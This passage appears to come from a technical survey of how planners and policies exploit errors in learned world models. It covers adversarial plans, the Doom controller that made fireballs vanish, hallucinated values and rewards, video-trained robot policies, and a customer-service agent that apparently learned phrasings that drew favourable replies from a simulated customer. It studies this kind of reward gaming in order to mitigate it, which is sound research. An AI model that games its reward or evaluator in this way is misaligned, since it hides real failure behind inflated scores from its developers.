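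The check helped all seven planners with adversarial rates of 14% or more, though not all of the gains were statistically significant. In the lower half of the table, it reduced success in five of six cases, by as much as 15 points. The researchers recommend first measuring a planner's adversarial rate on about 50 separate problems and leaving the planner unchanged if the rate is low. At 30 rounds per search, this requires executing 1,500 plans, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a robot.

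A planner can in principle also exploit the inverse model. When the search on Wall ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%. The longer search may have found plans that exploit errors in both networks, although it did not reduce success on Cube.

### Retraining the model for its planner

Agrawal and colleagues changed the world model instead of the planner's score. They suspected that the gradient search was taking the model into states unlike its training data, where errors compound.

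Their first remedy, Online World Modeling, applies DAgger to this problem. The gradient planner makes a plan, a simulator executes it, and the states that really follow become new training data. The second, Adversarial World Modeling, needs no simulator. For each recorded step, the software calculates the small change to the state and action that most increases the model's prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state despite that change:

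minimise over the model: max over small δ, δ′ of ‖f(s + δ, a + δ′) − s_next‖²

The percentages below are success rates over 50 problems per task, with replanning, so gaps of a few points mean little.

| Task | Gradient planner | With corrected trajectories | With adversarial training | Cross-entropy, original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
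| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

With adversarial training, the gradient planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method in about a tenth of the time. The corrected trajectories helped only in PointMaze, which surprised the researchers because they directly target the planner's own mistakes. The researchers mapped the predicted loss around a plan and found a rough surface with many false low points. Adversarial training smoothed this surface, but the corrected trajectories barely changed it. They conclude that more data alone will not make gradient planning work.

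That conclusion does not apply to all planners. Better data removed most of the cross-entropy method's failures on Wall after Tian and colleagues found the wrong labels. A gradient planner can also fail because a model that is accurate at every recorded point can still slope the wrong way between those points.

Adversarial training changes the action but keeps the same target, so the model learns to ignore differences in action smaller than the permitted change. This is a problem for tasks such as grasping a cup by its rim, where a few millimetres determine whether the grasp succeeds. Large changes to the state also worsened results in the researchers' own tests on Wall.

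### Gradients through long rollouts

A rollout's gradient becomes less useful as the rollout gets longer. As with multi-step training losses, small differences grow or shrink at every step. With a growth factor of 1.1 per step, the first of 80 actions can affect the final state about 1,900 times as strongly as the last, so no single step size suits both early and late actions.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRASP, a planner that avoids the long chain of predictions by treating every intermediate state as a free variable. GRASP starts with a rough guess at all the states between start and goal, then adjusts states and actions together until each state follows from the one before. This allows it to compute all the steps in parallel.

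This freedom creates a new way to exploit the model. The researchers took states far from the goal and shifted each one very slightly along the gradient. The model then predicted that doing nothing would reach the goal in a single step. Real states fill only a thin region of the space of possible inputs, and the model can predict almost anything for a state slightly outside it.

GRASP therefore blocks the gradient with respect to the state that enters the model and uses only the gradient with respect to the action. It minimises

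Σ‖F(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖² + wΣ‖F(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − g‖²

where F is the world model, w is a weight, and the bar means that the optimiser treats that state as fixed. The second sum pulls every predicted state towards the goal. The planner also adds random noise to the states, so that a path that runs straight through a wall can jump to one that goes round it. At intervals it returns to ordinary gradient steps on a complete rollout. Without those steps, success on PushT was 1.6% instead of 59%. Letting the state gradients through gave 46.6%.

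| Plan length on PushT | Cross-entropy | Plain gradient | GRASP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 steps | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 60 steps | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 80 steps | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

These figures count a plan as successful if it reaches the goal in the learned model. They show that GRASP searches better at long range, but a planner that finds more plans that succeed in the model may also find more that fail outside it. In *GRASP*, a conference poster on the same work, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues argue that action gradients are trustworthy because actions have few dimensions and the training data cover them densely. Tian and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, since their planners varied only actions and still found adversarial plans.

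### What replanning corrects

One reply to these failures is that most robots replan from a new image every few steps, which clears accumulated drift. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) adds that noisy predictions can then produce a successful path if their direction is roughly right.

Replanning limits accumulated drift, but it may not be necessary at every step. In *AdaReP*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm open a door and rearrange blocks, and made a new plan only when the observed state was too far from the predicted one. The permitted distance was smaller where small motions had large effects, such as near a door's hinge. The arm succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 of 50 when it replanned at every step, and the planner used the model over 80% less.

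Replanning also allows second attempts, so an agent that walks into a wall can turn round. In Tian and colleagues' tests of DINO-WM on Wall, the cross-entropy method reached the goal in 54% of problems with its first plan and 88% after a second. Each search stopped after ten rounds, before the plans deteriorated. On Cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%, while the round-trip check reached 79% without replanning and 81% with it.

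Frequent replanning can even do harm if the planner ignores how soon a plan reaches the goal. Many planners look five steps ahead, score only the fifth predicted state, and then execute one step. A plan that reaches the goal at step five therefore scores as well as one that gets there at once. After one step the planner starts again with a new five-step deadline, so it can keep putting off its arrival. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, call this "horizon-reset procrastination". With LeWM on PushT, the cross-entropy method solved 34% of problems when it replanned after every block of actions, and 90% when it executed all five blocks first. The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Agrawal and colleagues' cross-entropy planner also replanned after every block, but solved 92% with DINO-WM.

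*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, which Vesessook and Yang presented at ICML in 2026, found the same mismatch. Scoring the state at the end of the part of the plan that is executed fixed planning on PushT and TwoRoom, but it wasn't enough for a navigation task in which the route to the goal first leads away from it. On that task, planning with the best score based on distance or estimated value succeeded 26.5% of the time, while planning through intermediate waypoints succeeded 78.8% to 92.7%.

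These failures can occur even with an accurate model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model with the simulator, so that every prediction was exact. The planner looked only five steps ahead, and success on sixteen robot tasks still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five to twenty steps away. With the learned model and distant goals, replanning raised success from 23% to 30%, predicting as far as the goal gave 47%, and using subgoals from an expert's demonstration gave 76%.

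The most serious limit on replanning is that the model stays the same, so an error in predicting what closing the gripper will do recurs at every replan. In the earlier example, the hasty grasp works 5% of the time and the careful one 80%, but the model's predictions favour the hasty one. If a miss leaves the cup in place, the planner chooses the hasty grasp again. Ten hasty attempts have only a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, half that of a single careful attempt.

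If a mistake can be permanent, more attempts don't make up for a less reliable grasp. Suppose one miss in five knocks the cup off the table. A robot that keeps trying the hasty grasp then eventually gets the cup 21% of the time, compared with 95% for one that keeps trying the careful grasp.

Some violations of safety limits are also permanent, and a new image shows one only after it has happened. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* reports how often a violation followed within ten steps of a plan in simulated tests. For most planners, this happened about once in 30 steps when the plan broke the safety limit in the model, and about once in 2,000 when the model predicted that the plan was safe. The model's predictions were therefore a useful warning here, unlike the scores in Tian and colleagues' tests. With a planner that used only successive convexification,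 however, which means solving a series of simplified versions of the planning problem, a violation followed a supposedly safe plan about once in 900 steps, more than twice as often as with the others.

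## Policies trained inside the model

A planner can exploit a model's error in one plan at a time. A policy trained in imagination can learn to exploit the same error repeatedly, because each update makes actions with high imagined returns more likely, and the policy keeps what it has learned when it later acts without the model.

In the cup task, for example, the hasty grasp works 95% of the time in the model but 5% in reality, while the careful grasp works 80% of the time in both. Suppose the policy initially chooses the hasty grasp 10% of the time. A simple policy update multiplies each grasp's probability by e raised to the power of its success rate in the model, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1.

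| Updates | Share of hasty grasps | Success in the model | Success in reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 82% | 73% |
| 10 | 33% | 85% | 55% |
| 20 | 69% | 90% | 28% |
| 30 | 91% | 94% | 12% |
| 40 | 98% | 95% | 7% |

Every update raises the policy's imagined return but lowers its real return. An engineer who watched only the imagined return would think the policy was steadily learning.

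The policy also drifts from the model's training data. If that data came from the starting policy, only a tenth of the recorded grasps were hasty. After forty updates, nearly all the imagined grasps are hasty, so training depends almost entirely on predictions based on little data.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* describes the problem as a game in which one player adjusts the simulator and the other looks for the policy whose value differs most between the simulator and the real environment. An ordinary training algorithm maximizes imagined returns rather than this difference, but it finds much the same policies when the highest returns come from simulator errors.

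### Fireballs that never came

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play Take Cover, a scenario in the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 attempts is above 750.

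The system has three parts. One network compresses each frame into 64 numbers. A second network uses those numbers and the agent's action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent dies. This network is recurrent, meaning it carries a set of internal numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. The third part, a controller with only 1,088 parameters, computes the action as a weighted sum of the compressed frame and the hidden state.

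Ha and Schmidhuber trained the two networks on 10,000 recordings of random play. They then evolved the controller entirely inside the model, using an algorithm that tries many sets of weights and focuses its search on those that keep the agent alive longest.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent made it vanish by moving in a particular way. Neither trick works in the actual game.

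Such tricks were easier to find because the controller could read the model's entire hidden state, whereas a person playing Doom sees only the screen. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to having access to the game engine's memory. Since each action also changes the next hidden state, the algorithm could find movements that steered the model towards states that produced no fireballs.

Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to make exploitation harder. The recurrent network predicts several possible next frames, each with a weight. A setting called the temperature (τ) controls how the software chooses among them. In the usual version of this method, the software raises each weight to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the network gives a monster a 10% chance of firing, that chance stays at 10% for τ = 1, rises to 13% for τ = 1.15, and falls to 1.2% for τ = 0.5 and to less than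 one in a billion for τ = 0.1.

The table shows the average score of controllers trained at each temperature, with the standard deviation between attempts.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
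| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that a controller exploited the model than the gap at τ = 0.10, although that gap is the largest in the table. At that temperature the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, because the software never samples the outcomes in which a fireball forms. Almost any controller scores close to 2,100, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing among them, and the one it selects does no better in the game than random play.

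Randomness helps because such a trick depends on the model responding to particular movements the same way each time. When every step includes a random draw, the same movements lead to different outcomes, so a controller needs a strategy that works in most of them. The randomness also makes the model harder than the real game, since fireballs take less predictable paths and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. The real game is easier for a controller that can cope with this, which would explain why the one trained at τ = 1.15 scored higher there than in the model.

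With too much randomness, survival depends more on luck and less on dodging, so the algorithm learns less from each attempt. The controller trained at τ = 1.30 scored only 753 in the game, although its results varied much less.

Scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature τ rises, so an engineer who relied on them would have chosen 0.10, the setting that did worst in the game. Finding the best setting, 1.15, required testing there.

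### Values that spread from impossible states

The algorithm in the Doom experiment scored each controller on whole rollouts. Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead store an estimated value for every state and action, and update one estimate from another. A single wrong prediction can then affect the estimates for distant states. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) calls these misleading estimates hallucinated values.

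They studied Dyna, which updates its estimates with both real and imagined steps. For an imagined step, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r̂ + γ max Q(ŝ′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s, α is a step size, the maximum is over the next action a′, and the hats mark the model's predictions. The update moves the value of a real state towards the value of a predicted one. If the predicted state can't occur, real experience never directly corrects its value, which depends instead on the initial estimates and on how the network generalises from other states.

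The test environment, Borderworld, is a 42-by-42 grid with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent can't enter. The researchers used a model that was perfect except for wrongly predicting that the agent could step into the border. A neural network could easily make this mistake, since moving west works almost everywhere else. The researchers also initialised every value to 1.

With γ = 0.9, stepping into the border from an adjacent square 20 steps from the goal appears to be worth 0.9, while the true path to the goal is worth about 0.14. Planning then spreads the false value to squares further from the border. At a square five steps from the border and 16 from the goal, walking away from the goal gets a value of 0.59, compared with 0.21 for walking towards it.

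Three versions of Dyna that update the values of real states towards those of simulated states improved little after an early rise, and their agents kept walking towards the border. Two versions that avoid such updates by running the model backwards collected far more reward. They start from a state the agent visited, predict which state might have come before it, and update the value of that earlier state towards the value of the real one. If the predicted earlier state is impossible, the error does little harm, because the agent never has to act there.

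The researchers built both the model's flaw and the high starting values into Borderworld, so it shows that hallucinated values can ruin a policy but not how often they do. They also tested the methods on three standard problems, using learned models. On Catcher and Puddleworld, the three versions that had failed in Borderworld did worse than Q-learning, which uses no model. On Cartpole, two of the three did better than Q-learning. The backward method that chains several steps did best on all three problems when the model stayed fixed. But the likely predecessor of a state depends on the policy, so a backward model can become outdated as the policy changes.

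Continuing to train the model on new experience can correct falsely high values, because the agent seeks out the states that have them and collects data there. The agent avoids states with falsely low values, so it never collects the data that would correct them. Updating the model during training changed some of the experimental results, but the versions that update towards simulated states still generally did worse.

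### A robot policy trained on generated video

*WoVR* trains a much larger policy than the Doom controller, using a video generator with about five billion parameters as its world model. A separate network classifies each attempt as a success or failure from the generated frames. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares a group of imagined attempts and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. Most of the tests use LIBERO, a simulated robot manipulation benchmark, as the real environment. The policy starts from a single demonstration of each task.

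During training, the policy's success in the video model kept rising while its success in LIBERO lagged behind. The researchers attribute the gap to compounding errors and the policy's drift away from the model's training data.

To limit the build-up of errors, the researchers start some imagined rollouts close to the moment that decides the task. Suppose a grasp comes 160 frames into an attempt and the model generates eight frames at a time. A rollout from the beginning reaches the grasp only after 20 rounds of prediction, and by then the predicted object may be in the wrong place. A keyframe start gives the model recorded frames from just before the grasp, so it predicts the grasp in its first round. The researchers choose one starting moment per task, near the point where the original policy tends to fail.

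The researchers deal with the policy's drift by retraining the world model once, partway through. The first model learns from 1,500 attempts by the original policy. After some training in imagination, the improved policy makes 1,000 attempts in LIBERO, which the researchers use to update the model before training continues. Success in the model then matched success in LIBERO more closely.

To separate the effects, they removed one part at a time. The table gives success rates on two groups of ten tasks.

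| Version | Spatial | Object | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Model trained on 1,500 old attempts | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| Model trained on 2,500 old attempts | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Retrained model, no keyframe starts | 81.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| Full method | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

A thousand more attempts by the old policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand by the changed policy added 6.7, so the data's coverage mattered more than its quantity. Keyframe starts added 2.8 points. The figures are consistent with 500 trials per group. If that is the group size, the 2.8-point gain could be chance, but the five-point advantage of the changed policy's data over the same amount of old-policy data probably isn't.

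Most of the improvement, 25.8 of the 32.5 points, came without retraining the model. In these tests, the model's errors limited how much the policy improved but did not make the policy worse than before.

Training in imagination also made better use of limited real experience. Training directly in the simulator with the same 2,500 attempts raised average success across the four LIBERO groups from 40.5% to 44.6%, while WMPO, an earlier video-based method, reached 50.9% and WoVR reached 69.5%. On the group with the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve on the original 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%.

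The gains carried over to physical robots, each tested on three tasks with 30 trials per task. On a Franka arm, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, and success at picking up a banana rose from 36.7% to 86.7%. On the AgileX Piper, whose control is less precise, the average rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. With a stronger starting policy on the same arm, it rose from 34.4% to 56.7%.

### Paying less for doubtful success

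Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, published in September, keep the world model fixed and reduce the reward when its video looks unreliable. They train a detector by having the world model predict the results of recorded actions and comparing the generated video with the real recording. The detector learns to estimate the mismatch from the generated frames, the actions and two reference images. During training in imagination, where no recording of the true outcome exists, its score H changes the reward R to

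R̂ = (1 − αH)R

With H = 0.8, an apparent success worth 1 counts as 0.76 if α is 0.3, and as 0.2 if α is 1. GRPO then favours a reliable success over a doubtful one. If the model wrongly shows an attempt failing, the attempt still earns 0, so the formula can't correct that error.

Chen and colleagues compared this method with their own version of WoVR, which omits the retraining step.

| Method | Spatial | Goal | Object | Average |
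| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | 61.5% | 48.2% | 36.3% | 48.7% |
| WoVR without retraining | 69.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 60.9% |
| HaWMPO | 77.2% | 61.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |

All these results use α = 0.3. The Goal tasks, where the generated video drifted more, did better with α = 1, reaching 66.2%. Finding the right α for each group of tasks requires real tests, much as it did for the temperature in Doom.

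The results don't show that discounting is better than retraining. Chen and colleagues' version of WoVR reached 49.6% on the Object tasks, but in *WoVR*'s own tests even the versions without retraining reached at least 76.2%. That difference between the two set-ups is far larger than the 2.6 points that discounting added there. On a physical G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the original policy in 27, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

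The detector worked well in a small test. In 50 clips that people labelled, it ranked a hallucinated clip as more suspicious than an accurate one 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Sharp, attractive video is therefore a poor sign that the model's prediction is right.

### More accurate simulators, no better walkers

The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls exploitation by a policy the most stringent test of a learned simulator. A model that fails this test may still be good enough to rank policies over short horizons. *PrimeSim* (2026) checks a video model directly by measuring a policy's success in both the model and the reference simulator, before and after the policy is trained in imagination.

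*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows why prediction accuracy can't replace such a check. Singh rebuilt the Robotic World Model, a network that predicts how the four-legged robot ANYmal D moves. Policies train on 100 imagined steps per update, or two seconds of walking. Singh trained policies inside 33 versions of the simulator and tested them in a separate physics model.

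Only the released simulator and lightly altered copies of it produced policies that walked. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still, including one that predicted the test physics one step ahead more accurately than the released simulator. Singh also trained 18 copies of the released simulator further on data from the test physics. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Twenty additional training steps at the original learning rate were enough to cause this failure.

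Some of the falls may be due to the separate network that predicts when the robot has fallen. It trains only on true states, not on the simulator's predictions, and the 200 seconds of recorded walking available to Singh contain no falls. A policy trained in a simulator built from that recording may therefore receive no penalty for movements that would topple the robot.

Singh tested one robot with one gait, entirely in simulation, and the simulators built from scratch used about 0.1% of the data reported for the original. In this set-up, improvements in short-range prediction did not indicate whether a policy would walk, though the audit doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant in general. Running the original developers' walking policy inside each simulator ranked the simulators better than short-range accuracy did, but this was only a secondary test.

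### Diamonds from recordings

A major success of training in imagination comes from the video game Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player must gather materials and make a series of tools, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data. Its agents played the real game throughout training, for up to 100 million steps, so the world model kept receiving data on the current policy's behavior.

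Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed that source of correction. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned only from existing recordings and never played the game during training. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It also used a hundredth of the data of VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from recordings. (Being first to obtain a diamond doesn't mean obtaining one reliably.)

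Several features of the method limit how much the model's errors can harm the policy. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded situation, so the model doesn't have to generate a whole game. The policy first learns to imitate the recordings. Later training penalises it for moving away from a frozen copy of this imitator, which keeps its actions closer to those in the data.

The update also depends only on whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, not on by how much, so a hugely overrated outcome has no more influence than a slightly good one. This matters because, as Kwa and colleagues proved, penalising distance from an old policy gives little protection when a few errors are enormous. But an error that makes a bad action look even slightly better than expected can still push the policy towards that action.

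Hafner and colleagues also train the model to predict clean frames directly, because the usual alternative left subtle errors that accumulated over long videos. They add slight noise to past frames, as GameNGen's developers did. The paper presents all this as one system, and the diamond result alone doesn't show how much each part contributed.

### Language models as training environments

AI agents that use software or deal with customers also need somewhere to practise. Building a working copy of a company's systems is slow, so some developers have a language model simulate them. The agent sends a command or message, and the language model writes the reply the tool, website or customer might give. Such a simulator is a world model whose states and predictions are text.

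Several groups report good results from training agents in simulated environments. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), open models trained on simulated experience outperformed GPT-4o and approached o4-mini on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that the same project got better results from training in a simulated office environment than in the real one, perhaps because the simulated replies were more consistent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which covers seven kinds of environment with one model, also reports that training in simulation matched or exceeded training in real environments. Simulation also lets developers control how hard the tasks are and how much the agent sees.

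The survey describes a familiar problem, "hallucination drift", in which an agent explores situations not covered by the simulator's training data and the replies stop resembling those of any real system. A language model acting as the simulator can also answer the same command differently at different times. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reduces this inconsistency by storing earlier commands and replies for the simulator to use.

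When one language model checks another's simulation, it can miss errors that both make. *EnvSimBench* (2026) therefore compares simulated replies with results that a program has verified. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) replays the agent's actions in the real environment to see whether they are still valid. Its simulator uses a store of real recordings and tracks earlier changes. Actions chosen in this simulator remained valid more often than those chosen in ordinary language-model simulators.

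In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly measured what looks like exploitation. They trained a customer-service agent to carry out requests by changing a real database, while a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer. A program scored the agent by comparing the final database with the correct version, so the reward was sound and only the customer was simulated.

One agent trained with the simulated customer at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its replies predictable, and another at 1.0, which makes them more varied. The first agent earned higher rewards and learned faster. In tests with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the customer, the first agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although it stayed high with the original customer. The second agent's score held steady or improved and eventually passed the first agent's.

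Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores fit this explanation but don't prove it, since an agent could also become too used to one customer's style without gaining an unfair advantage. Both customers were language models, so the test doesn't show how either agent would do with people. As in the Doom experiment, training reward was higher at the low temperature, and only a test outside the training environment revealed the problem.

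## Reward assigned to states that could not occur

In Zeng and colleagues' customer-service experiment, a program computed the reward from a real database. A policy trained on generated video usually has no such check, so its reward comes from a function that classifies the predicted frames, for example by whether the gripper is holding the cup. Whether engineers write this function by hand or train it on labelled recordings, they design it for frames a camera could take. Once a rollout has drifted, the function may receive frames no camera could produce, such as a cup whose rim has merged with a finger. It still returns a number, which the optimiser uses like any other, so the prediction error becomes a reward error.

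### A bullseye that the reward function missed

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies this problem in Shooter, a simplified video game. A ship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires upwards at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for a hit, or 20 for a hit in the centre. The shape of the explosion shows whether the hit was in the centre.

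The world model predicts each pixel of the next image from the seven-by-five-pixel window around it. Suppose the ship fires and the bullet reaches the centre of a target four steps later. The model predicts the bullet's flight correctly. But for some pixels of the explosion, the bullet lies outside the window, so the model incorrectly predicts an explosion that never appears in the game.

No recording contains this image, so recorded play can't show what reward it should get. The rules of the game don't determine the reward either, since two reward functions can give the same reward for every possible screen and different rewards for this impossible one. Talvitie's "perfect" reward function gives 0 because the image has none of the correct explosions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shot is worth −1 + 0.9⁴ × 20, or about 12.1, in the game. In the model it is worth −1, so planning with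 the model favors not firing.

Unlike the error about the hasty grasp, which created a false reward, this one hides a real reward. Both errors can occur even when the reward function is correct for every real state.

### Fitting reward to the model's own states

Talvitie's remedy is to label the model's states with the rewards that the same actions really earn. Run the model and the game side by side from the same state, with the same actions. Let sₜ be the real state after t steps and ŝₜ the predicted one. The hallucinated reward error is the average, over such paired rollouts, of

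Σ γᵗ |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(ŝₜ, aₜ)|

where R is the true reward and R̂ is the reward function used in the model. In the example, the perfect reward function contributes an error of 0.9⁴ × 20, or about 13.1, at the moment of the hit. A function that gives the malformed explosion 20 points contributes nothing, although the predicted image is still wrong.

Talvitie proves that this quantity bounds the error in the model's predicted returns if the environment is deterministic and the actions in the rollouts don't depend on the state. This bound is tighter than the usual one, which adds the reward error on real states to a penalty for every wrongly predicted state, as if the reward there could be wrong by the maximum amount.

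The software reduces the error by adding each predicted image, paired with the real reward at that step, to the reward model's training data. Talvitie tested this with a planner that tried each possible action in 50 random rollouts of 20 steps. The dynamics model had also trained on its own predictions, which made its rollouts more stable but could not widen its window. Planning failed with the perfect reward function and did poorly with a reward model fitted only to real images. With a reward model fitted to the predicted images, it did about as well as planning with a perfect model.

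Improving the reward model could not fully make up for unstable rollouts. In another version of the game, the centres of the targets moved from side to side, which the model could not predict. With ordinary dynamics training, fitting the reward model to hallucinated images raised the score above random play, but also training the dynamics model on its own predictions raised it much further.

The method requires restarting the environment from chosen states, which is easy in a game and hard with a robot. Talvitie also drew some of the starting states from the best policy's play, so the training data already contained good shots.

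A more basic limit appears when the hallucinated state looks normal. Suppose the world model predicts the same image of a cup in the gripper after a careful grasp that works and a hasty one that misses. The image is labeled 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a reward model that sees only the current image can do no better than learn the average, which doesn't help the planner choose between the grasps. The malformed explosion was easier to correct because it looked different from anything in the real game.

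### Separating the two errors

*On Training in Imagination* gives the dynamics and the reward model separate terms in one bound. Let ε be the largest one-step error in the predicted state and ε_r the largest error in the reward. L and K are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy, as before, and L_r is the reward's. For deterministic dynamics, the gap between imagined and real return is at most

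ε_r/(1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + K)ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL(1 + K)))

The formula holds only if γL(1 + K) is below 1. With γ = 0.9, L = 0.9, L_r = 1 and both errors equal to 0.01, the reward error contributes at most 0.1. The dynamics error contributes up to 0.47 if the policy ignores the state (K = 0), as in Asadi and colleagues' bound, and up to 3.9 if K is 0.2. Reward errors add up along the rollout, while dynamics errors also change later states and actions.

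The bound held in all 525 test cases but was about 65 times larger than the actual gap in the median case. It is therefore a poor estimate of the loss in any particular system, though it was almost exact in a few cases.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derive a simpler version for a fixed sequence of T actions. With no discounting and L = 1, the limit is L_r εT(T − 1)/2 + ε_r T. If ε and ε_r are both 0.01 and L_r is 1, then over fifty steps the dynamics error can contribute up to 12.25 and the reward model error up to 0.5. The dynamics term grows with the square of the horizon because the reward model scores states that are increasingly far from the real ones.

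Their proof also shows when accuracy on real states is enough for a reward model. If its output changes slowly as the state changes, a small drift can't change the reward much. Talvitie's perfect reward function lacked this property, since a few wrong pixels cut the reward from 20 to 0. The learned reward models generalised to similar images, which may be why they did better even before they were trained on hallucinated images. In grasping, however, the true reward jumps from 0 to 1 within a few millimetres at the rim, so a reward model must either follow the jump, which gives it a large L_r, or smooth it out and misjudge real grasps.

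### Dividing data between the two models

More data reduces both errors, but not equally fast. *On Training in Imagination* assumes that the dynamics error shrinks as N^−α and the reward error as N^−β, where N is the number of samples for the model in question. Minimising the bound for a fixed budget gives

N_dyn/N_rew = (α/β) × m × (c_rew/c_dyn) × (ε/ε_r)

where c_dyn and c_rew are the costs per sample, and m = γL_r(1 + K)/(1 − γL(1 + K)) measures how much more a dynamics error matters than a reward error of the same size. At this ratio, the last unit of money lowers the bound equally whichever model it goes to.

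In a small synthetic environment, the fitted exponents were 0.11 for the dynamics and 0.96 for the reward, so ten times more data cut the reward error by about 89% but the dynamics error by only 22%. The reward model had to predict only one number, while the dynamics model had to predict a whole state, so the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

Suppose we use these exponents, the earlier values of γ, L and L_r, and K = 0, and the remaining dynamics error is 20 times the reward error. The formula then gives about 11 recorded transitions per reward label if the two cost the same, and about 109 if a label costs ten times as much as a transition.

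Numbers like these are unreliable because m depends on worst-case constants. In one set of tests, the recommended ratio was typically almost 2,000 times the best one. Replacing the constants with measured effects on the return reduced the typical error to about 5%, but measuring those effects may be impractical for large systems. The formula is more useful for showing which way to shift spending. For example, longer horizons and more expensive labels both favour spending on dynamics data.

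### Why noise averages out and bias doesn't

A policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises its expected return fastest. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, estimates this gradient from sampled rollouts and makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. *On Training in Imagination* proves that random errors in the reward leave the estimate correct on average if each error has a mean of zero and is drawn independently of everything before it. The errors make the estimate less precise, but the variance they add is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts.

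Cheap, noisy labels can therefore be a good choice. If doubling the spending on each rollout's labels cuts the noise variance by less than half, using the extra money to label more rollouts instead reduces the total noise further.

This doesn't contradict the optimiser's curse, because REINFORCE averages over new errors in every rollout instead of picking the highest estimate.

A trained reward model, however, usually gives the same wrong score each time it receives the same frames. Suppose a policy uses the hasty grasp a fraction p of the time. Its real success rate is 0.80 − 0.75p, so it should use the hasty grasp less. If the reward model accepts 95% of hasty grasps, the average reward is 0.80 + 0.15p, and the gradient pushes the policy to use the hasty grasp more. Sampling a thousand rollouts instead of ten makes the algorithm follow this wrong gradient more consistently.

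The paper proves the general version, in which a systematic error adds its own gradient to the true one and averaging does not remove it. (An error that is the same for every state and action is harmless in rollouts of fixed length because it has no gradient.) Both results assume that the rollouts come from the real environment. In imagined rollouts, errors in the dynamics add a further bias, even if the reward labels have only random noise.

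### Whether the video or the reward model is wrong

A false success can come from the generated video or from the model that scores it. *DreamTrue* (2026) isolates the first source by having people label the outcomes in generated videos. The videos followed 240 action sequences from four robot policies, and a simulator supplied the true outcomes. Baseline world models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. According to a line fitted to the apparent and true success rates, a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 91% of the time. The videos therefore overstated success most for the worst policies. The paper's model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

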